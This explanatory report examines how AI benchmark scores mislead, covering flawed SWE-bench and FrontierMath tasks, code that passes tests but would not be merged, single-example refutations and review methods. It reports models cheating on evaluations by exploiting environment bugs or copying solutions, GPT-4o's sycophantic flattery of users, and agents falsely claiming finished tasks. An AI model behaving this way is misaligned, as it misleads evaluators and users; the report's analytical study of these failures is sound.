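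OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. That estimate is more comparable to the 16.4% minimum for SWE-bench Verified than to the 59.4%, which covers only selected tasks.

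The second audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes. This was the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it on 4.1%. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That estimate is unsurprisingly lower than one that also includes lax tests, since it covers only ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests.

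FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked them. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

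Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version of FrontierMath "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". For a model tested on both versions, any increase reflects a change in the test rather than the model. A secondary account, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Wrong answer keys would have this effect if they had been lowering every model's score. A claim about which model is best could therefore still hold after the correction, but a list of rows that a model failed on the old version would need rechecking.

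### Code that passes its tests

To find false passes, someone has to examine outputs that the grader accepted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this twice for code by asking whether pull requests (proposed code changes) that pass the tests are good enough for a project to merge (adopt).

The first review, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), drew on only 18 tasks. They were large, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines of changed code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests that project maintainers had written on 38% of the tasks (95% interval ±19 points). METR's staff then read a subset of the model's pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

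The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the human solutions averaged about 17 lines. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

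Maintainers' opinions vary too, so METR gave them 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

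Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers turn down good AI code about as often as good human code. The 68% also has an uncertainty interval of about 13 points either side, which METR's error bars don't include. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained mainly by fussy reviewers.

The maintainers rejected some pull requests because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Verbose or unconventional code is a failure for a project that has to maintain it, but perhaps not for someone who needs a quick fix on their own computer. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many tasks went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code, while the share that maintainers would merge barely rose. In a comparison based on the tests, these tasks would be gained rows, even though maintainers would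 reject both models' code.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for newer ones.

The main results also assume that every pull request that failed the tests deserved to fail. METR checked the 31 failing pull requests, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid fix on only one task (3.7%). OpenAI found flaws in 82 of 500 tasks (16.4%), but the two results do not necessarily conflict. With only 27 tasks, the true rate in METR's check could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI was judging whether the tests were fair, not whether a particular model's failed attempt was correct. Corrections based on OpenAI's audit would turn some failures into passes, while those based on METR's would turn many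 passes into failures.

### Broken and illegitimate runs

Sometimes the key and the grader are sound but something goes wrong during the run. Software tests often depend on particular versions of other programs, and if one is missing, a correct fix can fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that Epoch's evaluations use only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure. If the other 16 failed for every model, they would lower every score by up to 3.2 points. If they worked for the old model but broke for the new one, up to 16 rows would appear as losses.

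Illegitimate runs, by contrast, usually raise scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out. A grader that checks only the finished code can't distinguish such a copy from an original solution.

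Once an evaluator has detected an illegitimate run, it still has to decide how to score it, and the decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026) faced this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR classed a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task didn't allow. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

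- **Cheating runs count as failures:** 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. This is METR's standard method.
- **Cheating runs are left out:** 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **Cheating runs count as successes:** over 270 hours.

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's outputs are the same. Each method also has a bias. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

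In a comparison with an older model, the choice of scoring rule would affect Sol's results more, because METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. All three methods also count undetected cheating as success.

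## What a single failed example can refute

Suppose an analyst finds a row on which the new model fails, checks the answer key and the grader, and confirms with fresh runs that the old model does better. Whether this row refutes the developer's claim depends on the claim, because some claims can be true despite hundreds of such failures, while a single one is enough to refute others.

### What a failure specimen contains

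To serve as a failure specimen, a paired example such as the tungsten question from the invented evaluation needs a record like this:

| Part | Tungsten specimen |
|---|---|
| Input | The question, with the system prompt and any earlier messages |
| Outputs | Old model: W. New model: Tu |
| Scores | 1 and 0, with a note that a person has checked the key and the grader |
| Settings | Model versions, temperature, tools and date |
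| Reruns | 20 fresh runs of each model: the old one was right 20 times, the new one once |
| Selection | Drawn at random from the 60 lost rows |

The input has to include earlier messages because some failures take several turns to appear. *FIGS* (2026) tests models for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) in conversations with several turns, and found that 94% of the failures it cites came after the model's first reply. An analyst who saves only the user's last message may be unable to reproduce such a failure.

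Readers can use the selection entry to judge how far they can generalise. A row drawn at random from the lost rows is a fair sample of them, but the most embarrassing row probably isn't.

### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Meaning | Effect of one verified specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Better on average | The mean score over all rows is higher | Leaves it standing |
| Better on most rows | More than half of the rows improve | Leaves it standing |
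| No worse on any row | No row has a lower pass probability | Refutes it |
| Safe to substitute | Switching does no unacceptable harm to people who rely on the old model | Weakens it, or refutes it if this failure alone is unacceptable |
| Better for a stated reason | The average rose because of a particular cause | Weakens it if that cause should have improved this row, and refutes it if the cause is meant to work on every such row |

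One row in 1,000 can change an average by at most 0.1 points. If the row comes from the test, the average already includes it, so citing the tungsten answer as a reason to doubt the 2-point gain counts the same loss twice.

The claim that a model is better on most rows is literally false here, because only 80 of the 1,000 invented rows improved. The count is enough to refute it, without a failed example. A developer may mean that most of the rows that changed got better, which is true, since 80 of those 140 rows improved. One more row that got worse would not change either conclusion.

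A developer who writes "no regressions" in release notes is claiming, perhaps unintentionally, that the new model is no worse on any row. One verified example of the new model doing worse refutes this. The developer can make a narrower claim instead, such as no regressions on medical questions, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Whether a model is safe to substitute depends on how bad its failures are. A wrong chemical symbol counts slightly against the new model, while a lethal medication dose could rule it out. OpenAI made this kind of judgement in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, at avoiding two kinds of disallowed content, threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative material. OpenAI's researchers read the sexually exploitative outputs and judged that they broke the company's policy but were of low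 severity. Reading examples can therefore make a measured decline less worrying as well as more. On threatening hate speech, OpenAI noted only that another of its models, o4-mini, performed about as badly, which doesn't reassure someone switching from GPT-4o. OpenAI promised to improve both categories.

A claim about the reason for an improvement can be false even when the improvement is real. An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, gives an example from research on how language models work internally. The model has to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Results over the whole test supported the hypothesis that a feature, a pattern in the model's activations, was involved in this task. But the feature mattered only when the repeated name came first, as it does here,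 and played no part when the sentence began "Mary and John". One sentence with that order would refute the claim that the model uses the feature whenever it does the task, without changing the average effect.

Even perfect results wouldn't prove the stated reason correct. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that altering part of a model's activations can change its behaviour while creating only an illusion of having found the feature responsible for that behaviour.

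### One row with a shared cause

A single failed example can cast doubt on an average if it exposes a fault in how the evaluation scored answers. For example, if a grader rejects "one hundred and two" because the key is "102", the same fault affects every other correct answer that spells out a number.

Suppose the old model wrote such answers on 40 of the 1,000 rows and the new model on 10, and all 50 were right. The corrected totals would be 740 for the old model and 730 for the new one, so the reported gain of 2 points would become a loss of 1 point.

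The failed example is a reason to distrust the average until someone has found and rescored the affected rows under both conditions, but it doesn't establish this reversal by itself. If both models had spelled out 25 correct answers, the gain would still be 2 points.

The analyst also has to show that the suspected cause is the real one. With a grader, the analyst can easily test this by replacing "one hundred and two" with "102", changing nothing else, and grading the answer again. If the score goes from 0 to 1, the spelled-out number caused the failure, and because the grader is an ordinary program, it will treat other answers the same way. A failure inside a language model is harder to generalise from. The new model's mistake about tungsten might come from a weakness in chemistry, a habit of abbreviating English names, or something peculiar to that question.

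Knowing the cause of a failure isn't enough to know how many rows it affects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in its servers, rather than in a grader, that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer inputs. About 0.8% of requests were misrouted when the fault began on 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. An engineer who traced one bad answer to this fault on the first day would have had good reason to suspect every answer from those machines, but couldn't have worked out from that one answer how many others there were.

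### From specimen to rejected claim

The argument from a specimen to a rejected claim has four premises:

1. The failure is real: the new output is wrong or worse, and the old one was not.
2. It repeats.
3. It falls within the claim, which covers inputs and settings like these.
4. The claim forbids it: if the claim were true, this failure wouldn't exist.

If all four premises are true, the claim is false. Defending the claim requires rejecting at least one premise, and each could be false for a different reason.

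**The failure may not be real.** The answer key or the grader may be wrong, or the old output may be flawed as well, as in the satellite conversation that Dutta and colleagues published.

**A failure may not repeat.** In Xu and Wu's study, only about half of the rows lost in a single run were reliably worse over 50 runs. But a failure that disappears on a second attempt isn't always harmless. Another of Anthropic's faults appeared only sometimes, depending on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

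Reruns can easily miss rare failures. If the new model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 reruns will all look fine. Testing whether a model gets worse on a row takes many runs, because it requires estimating the model's pass probability. But one genuine occurrence is enough to refute the claim that a model *never* gives a certain kind of answer, even if nobody can reproduce it.

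**The example may fall outside the claim.** In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep its messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had found no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. Users were already complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two earlier changes. When Anthropic investigated with a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop from the new instruction, and the company removed the instruction four days after release. A user's failed coding session wouldn't have contradicted the original claim, which covered only the evaluations Anthropic had run, but it would have counted against the conclusion that the instruction was safe to release. A failure must also come from the setting the claim covers. The three changes didn't affect developers who used the models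 directly through Anthropic's API, so a failure in Claude Code was no evidence against that service.

A single failed example refutes a claim only if the claim rules it out. A higher average is compatible with any particular failure, and a vague claim may be compatible with every result. If a developer says only that a model has a better personality, critics and defenders can argue indefinitely about whether one unpleasant reply counts against that claim. An analyst can avoid this by writing down what would refute the claim before looking at any outputs.

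### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

- **Offline evaluations**, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
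- **A/B tests** suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. These tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

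OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

People in the A/B test may well have liked the new version, but it didn't follow that the version was safe to give everyone. The test was also weak evidence of safety because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update. Training a model to earn approval should raise its score on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are better.

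The testers' remarks weren't specimens in the sense used here, because OpenAI has published no saved conversation from before the release with the old and new replies side by side, and "felt slightly off" doesn't identify an output that anyone could rerun. The warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. According to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the company meant only its formal testing. The specificity matters because OpenAI could have tested a complaint about flattery by writing suitable prompts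 and comparing the two versions' answers.

The public did produce examples after the release. In one, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". The reply doesn't refute that announcement, because the article gives neither a number of reruns nor the previous version's reply to the same question. Altman later described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version to which OpenAI returned. The previous version might therefore have been just as encouraging, in which case the update did no worse on this question.

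OpenAI's account is useful evidence of what the company measured and how it reached its decision, because it includes details that reflect badly on the company. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers or the A/B tests. But OpenAI wrote both after it knew how the release had turned out, when a vague remark about the model's behaviour could easily look like a clear warning. The fuller post-mortem omits evaluation scores, A/B results and the number of testers, and it doesn't say how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers say that something feels off about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones, the remark only doubles the odds that an update is bad.

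Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is a fair criticism of this release, but one bad outcome can't establish that testers' impressions should usually take precedence. OpenAI could have delayed the release and found out what was bothering the testers without settling that question.

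### Selected and vivid examples

The usual objection to single examples is that people choose them after seeing the results. A critic can search the 60 lost rows for the worst answer, and the developer can reply with the best of the 80 gained rows. Searching can also make chance look like a strong result. Suppose both models have an even chance of being right on each of 240 rows, and an analyst runs each model five times per row. There is about a 21% chance that on at least one row the old model passes all five times and the new one fails all five. Tested on its own, that row would have a p-value below 0.01. Fresh runs on the same row would usually show that the difference was due to chance.

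Vivid examples also make it hard to judge how common a problem is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are serious however rare they are, but they don't show how often such crises occur. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, or whether one version was worse than another.

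Hand-picked examples can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. To find out what a neuron in a language model encodes, researchers often read the sentences that activate it most strongly. Research on BERT has shown that these sentences can make a neuron appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. This happens partly because common text datasets cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the remedy is to test the idea on several datasets. Someone who reads the ten worst failures from one benchmark can likewise mistake a peculiarity of the benchmark for a weakness of the model.

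These objections are strong when an analyst uses examples to show how common a failure is or what kind of failure is typical. They don't apply when the analyst uses one example to refute the claim that the new model is no worse on any row. If fresh runs confirm the loss on that row, the claim is false, regardless of how the analyst found it.

For the other uses, analysts can choose rows at random or by a rule they wrote down in advance. Random choice gives a fair picture of common failures but can miss rare ones. If 6 of the 60 lost rows are dangerous, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them 92% of the time; if only one is dangerous, the chance is one in three. A rule such as "read every lost row about medication" covers the rare cases that matter most, if the analyst thinks of them beforehand.

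The next step is to count how often the failure occurs. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI built a measure of sycophancy. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on it and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In a random sample of replies to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The random sample is the better evidence, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, which would give it an advantage on a fixed test scored in a similar way. Neither comparison includes the withdrawn April update, so neither shows how bad it was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that by October 2025 the company had created further test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

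A count should also cover the failures that a fix might cause. *FIGS* gave eight recent models a system prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy. Sycophancy fell clearly in all eight across 390 scenarios. But on 110 other scenarios, which test whether a model becomes cold or paternalistic, failures rose in all eight, significantly in five. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate went from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. *FIGS* rated about half of the new failures as 3 or 4 for severity. A developer who wrote that prompt in response to the soggy cereal cafe, and then tested only for sycophancy, would have recorded an improvement in every model.

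## Building and reading a counterexample table

OpenAI could count sycophantic replies after the GPT-4o episode because it had built an automatic measure of them. For most failures no such measure exists, so an analyst who has found one bad row has to find and count others like it by reading. A counterexample table records the results in a form that someone else can check. Here are five lines from a review of the invented evaluation of 1,000 questions, with the old model's figure first in each pair:

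| Row | Input | Old output | New output | Scores | Correct in 20 reruns | Grader | Cause | Severity | How selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chemical symbol for tungsten | W | Tu | 1, 0 | 20, 1 | Right | Abbreviates the English name? | Low | Random, from lost rows |
| 212 | 15% of 80 | 12 | Twelve | 1, 0 | 20, 20 | Wrong: rejects numbers in words | None | None | Random, from lost rows |
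| 388 | Maximum adult dose of paracetamol in 24 hours | 4 g | 8 g | 1, 0 | 20, 13 | Right | Unknown | High | Rule: every medication row |
| 2 | 17 × 6 | 112 | 102 | 0, 1 | 9, 20 | Right | Old model's carrying slip | Low | Random, from gained rows |
| 641 | Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar? | No | No, unless outdoors | 1, 1 | 20, 11 | Wrong: checks only the first word | Adds a false exception | High | Random, from rows both models passed |

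The reruns column counts answers that a person judged correct, so it can differ from the grader's count. Only rows 3, 388 and 641 are counterexamples. Row 212 is a grader fault and row 2 is a gain, but the analyst should keep both kinds of row in the table so that readers know how many suspected failures were false and how many rows improved.

Row 641 is the easiest to miss because both models scored 1, so it is neither gained nor lost. But the new model's advice could poison someone.

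### Which rows to read

An analyst could read all 60 lost rows and all 80 gained ones. If there were thousands, a random sample of each would be enough. In both cases the analyst also needs random samples of the rows where the scores agree, because a bad answer that the grader accepts gets the same score as a good one.

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) reports a test of a repair-prediction model on 1,500 cases. The researchers read the 81 cases that a second model had scored below 0.8. Many weren't failures, because the answer differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail. The researchers didn't read the other 1,419 cases, so they could have missed wrong answers that may have received high scores.

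Suppose reviewers read 220 of the 1,000 invented rows. Regardless of the grader's scores, they record a real loss if they judge the old output right and the new one wrong, and a real gain if they judge the reverse.

| Scores | Rows | Rows read | Real losses found | Real gains found | Estimated losses | Estimated gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 60 | 30 | 21 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Gained | 80 | 40 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 66 |
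| Both right | 640 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 26 | 38 | 70 | 92 |

Each estimate is the share found in the sample multiplied by the number of rows in that group. The three losses among the rows both models passed therefore represent about 19 in the full group. The estimated net gain is 92 − 70 = 22 rows, or 2.2 points, close to the reported 2. If the reviewers had read only the lost rows, they would have cut the 60 losses to 42, kept all 80 gains and estimated a net gain of 3.8 points. They would also have missed about 28 real losses, including the one about bleach.

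The estimate of 22 has a 95% margin of about 32 rows either way, so we can't tell from this review whether the new model is better. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the rows where the scores agree, because each one the reviewers read stands for several they didn't. Reading the rest of the lost rows would hardly narrow the margin.

A sample with no failures still has a margin of error. If 3% of the rows in a group were failures, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An analyst who finds no failures in 100 randomly chosen rows can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, or about 19 of the 640 rows that both models passed. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of rows read. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would require reading about 3,000 rows, more than this test contains.

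The rule assumes that rows are selected at random and that reviewers recognise failures. Neither the rule nor the weighting in the table applies to rows the analyst searched for. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) used an adaptive search to find failures in AI meeting assistants and sorted 1,049 findings by type. Overconfident paraphrases of ambiguous remarks were the largest group, at 27.3%. That percentage is their share of the findings and doesn't measure how often an assistant will misreport a meeting. A different search might also have found a different mixture.

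### Blind review with two readers

A reviewer who knows which output came from the new model may judge it more leniently or more harshly. The analyst can remove the model names, put the two outputs in random order and hide the scores until the reviewer has judged both. This doesn't always work, because models have recognisable styles. An easy check is to ask reviewers to guess which output came from the new model. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

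A reviewer who sees only lost rows also knows that one output in every pair scored 0. Mixing in gained rows and rows where the scores agree prevents this. These controls also show how often the reviewer finds fault with ordinary rows, as controls did in Zhong and colleagues' blind label check.

Two reviewers should judge the same rows separately and report how often they agreed before they discuss any differences. Raw agreement can be misleading, since two people who both write "low severity" on nearly every row will agree most of the time without reading closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

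κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), two people sorted 300 failed answers into six types. They agreed on 213 (71%), and kappa was 0.588, which means they would have agreed on about 30% by chance. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents that work together, four experts reached only 0.398 on one stage of failure, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people.

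Even careful reviewers often disagree about why an answer failed. Two reviewers can agree that nearly every answer is wrong and still give different reasons, so analysts should report agreement on the verdict separately from agreement on the cause. If agreement on causes is low, a statement such as "40% of losses were reasoning errors" depends a good deal on who reviewed the answers.

### Naming causes and testing them

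Reviewers usually start with a short free-form note on each failure, then group similar notes and write a definition for each group. A second reviewer applies the definitions to rows that weren't used to write them. It helps to allow "unknown" as a cause from the start, so that reviewers don't have to guess, and to allow more than one cause per row. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that the causes in its scheme occurred together on 50.1% of failures. A chart that assigns each failure a single cause would depend heavily on how reviewers chose among them.

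The analyst can test the suspected cause of the tungsten mistake with new questions, because each possible cause predicts different results. A habit of abbreviating English names should produce errors on sodium (Na), iron (Fe) and lead (Pb), but not on carbon or helium, whose symbols match their English names. A weakness in chemistry should produce errors on both kinds. If the model gets all the new questions right, the group contains only the tungsten row, and the analyst should change the cause to "unknown". The old model has to answer the same questions, or the test can't show that the problem came with the upgrade.

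*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses new examples to compare groups of failures found by people with groups found automatically. People used a tool called AdaVision, in which a user describes a group of pictures, such as bananas on kitchen counters. The tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion and runs the classifier on them. The user marks the failures, the tool searches for similar pictures, and the user refines the description. The automatic method, Domino, clusters the errors in an existing test set and writes a caption for each cluster.

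Each method proposed 30 groups covering six kinds of object. The researchers then retrieved new pictures for each description and labelled the first 50 that fitted it. These are the average failure rates for the stronger of two classifiers:

| Source of the description | Failure rate on new pictures |
|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.5% |
| Domino, two ways of writing captions | 8.6% and 7.3% |
| Plain description, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3% |

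The Domino figures exclude captions that made no sense or described the wrong object, which made up 61.6% of captions from one version and 33.3% from the other. Even a sensible caption could describe what the pictures had in common without identifying what made them hard. One described a woman on a chair holding a broom, but the classifier was wrong on only 10% of new pictures like that.

The comparison probably overstates AdaVision's advantage. Its users searched the same collection that later supplied the new pictures, and the researchers kept the five groups with the most failures for each object. Domino had only the classifier's few errors on a standard test set to work from, and both of its captioning methods are several years old. The gap may be a different size with current tools, but some captions clearly didn't describe a real weakness, and the only way to find out which was to try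 them on new pictures.

Sometimes people read the lost rows and find no pattern, as Zhong and colleagues did. They suggest tagging rows with properties such as negation or numerical reasoning and looking for tags that are more common among the losses. This can reveal a pattern too weak to notice by reading, but testing many subgroups can also produce false alarms.

### Language models as reviewers

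Many researchers now have a language model read the failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) has a model describe what went wrong in each failure, build a set of categories from the descriptions and then apply the categories to every failure. The project covered 83 models and 35 datasets, more than a team of people could read in full. The value of the results depends on how closely the model's labels match those of careful readers, and measured agreement varies widely.

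Some results are encouraging. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a model sorted failed agent runs into four broad types, such as getting stuck midway, and agreed with people on 37 of 40 examples. It was right on all ten examples in each of two types, but by the same reasoning as for the 100 rows, ten out of ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports second-hand that a model also agreed closely with experts on the 14 failure types in a 2025 scheme by Cemri and colleagues.

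Finer distinctions between failures are harder for models to make. The models tested in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) could sometimes identify a broad category of failure, but were unreliable at tracing it to a particular turn or deciding whether a later reply had repaired it. In *MAESTRO* (2026), models given the same outputs and definitions disagreed about specific causes.

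A model reviewer's labels can also show a pattern that isn't real. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* used a model to review twelve others in eleven languages, and a cause the researchers call collapse seemed to dominate everywhere. But the reviewer's labels barely agreed with people's (kappa 0.147). When the researchers gave the same reviewer the exact instructions that people had followed, kappa rose to 0.636 and the excess of collapse labels disappeared, so the original instructions had caused most of the disagreement. The researchers also traced one difference between the reviewer and the human readers to two translations that had lost an essential clause. The tested models had solved a different problem from the one in the answer key, and the reviewer labeled this as faulty reasoning.

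*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of invented and missed failures. Shen, Tang and colleagues asked reviewers to find the first mistake in a coding agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified, and included ten successful runs as controls without telling the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Reported a mistake in failed runs | Reported a mistake in successful runs |
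|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human engineer | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

The two GPT-6 models each reported mistakes in about 98% of failed runs, which would make them look best if there were no controls. But they also reported mistakes in about 80% of the successful runs used as controls, so their reports are little help in telling failed runs from successful ones. The 80% figure is rough because there were only ten controls, and some of the reported mistakes may have been real ones from which the agent recovered. The format may also explain part of the difference in results, since Claude and the engineer worked from specially prepared pages while the other models followed a prompt.

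Shen and colleagues then checked whether the reported mistakes had mattered. They restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before each one and at least 16 times from just after, and compared how often it went on to succeed. For 66% of the labels from the four OpenAI models, the success rate was no lower after the supposed mistake than before. Sixteen restarts can't rule out a small drop, but only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they tested showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more. In many cases the run was already lost by the time the reviewer noticed anything wrong. The engineer had the same difficulty, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. This suggests that reading a transcript is a poor way for either a person or a model to find where a run went wrong.

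Missed failures often look like successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the system's records show that they haven't. Model reviewers tended to accept these claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the job was done. For the same amount of human checking, the study's detectors found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best model reviewer.

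Adding more model reviewers may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five reviewing methods on the same underlying model and identified agent runs that at least four of the five judged wrongly. A majority vote would get these wrong too. For the same reason, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

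A model can agree closely with people's labels without having learned the intended task. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model can find the faulty step in an agent's run. One benchmark includes 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's builders had planted an error in each run, and in all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted step. Models trained on labels from these runs found the step at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 56% to 59% for untrained models. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. These models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which doesn't help them find the faulty step in an ordinary failure.

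Another of their results also shows gains and losses cancelling. On a benchmark of 163 failures, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each found the faulty step in 82. Both were right on only 36, so each was right on 46 that the other got wrong. The classifier did better on planted errors and GPT-4.1 on natural ones, and they tied because of the benchmark's mix of the two. An analyst choosing a model reviewer should therefore test it on failures from the evaluation being reviewed, with some successes mixed in, and report the agreement for each cause.

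Reviewers can't find a failure that leaves no sign in the text. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations along with users' notes, and some users were dissatisfied with replies in which the researchers could see nothing wrong, including one who wrote that the output "still sounded very AI".

### Publishing the rows

If an analyst publishes only the counterexamples, readers have to trust the selection, whereas with the full set of rows they can draw their own sample. Burnell and colleagues asked for such full releases in 2023. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also proposes a common format and introduces OpenEval, an archive in that format with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, along with the model's settings, response and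 scores. *measurement db*, an undated page from the Stanford group AIMS, lists a larger archive of 92.1 million responses from 781 AI systems.

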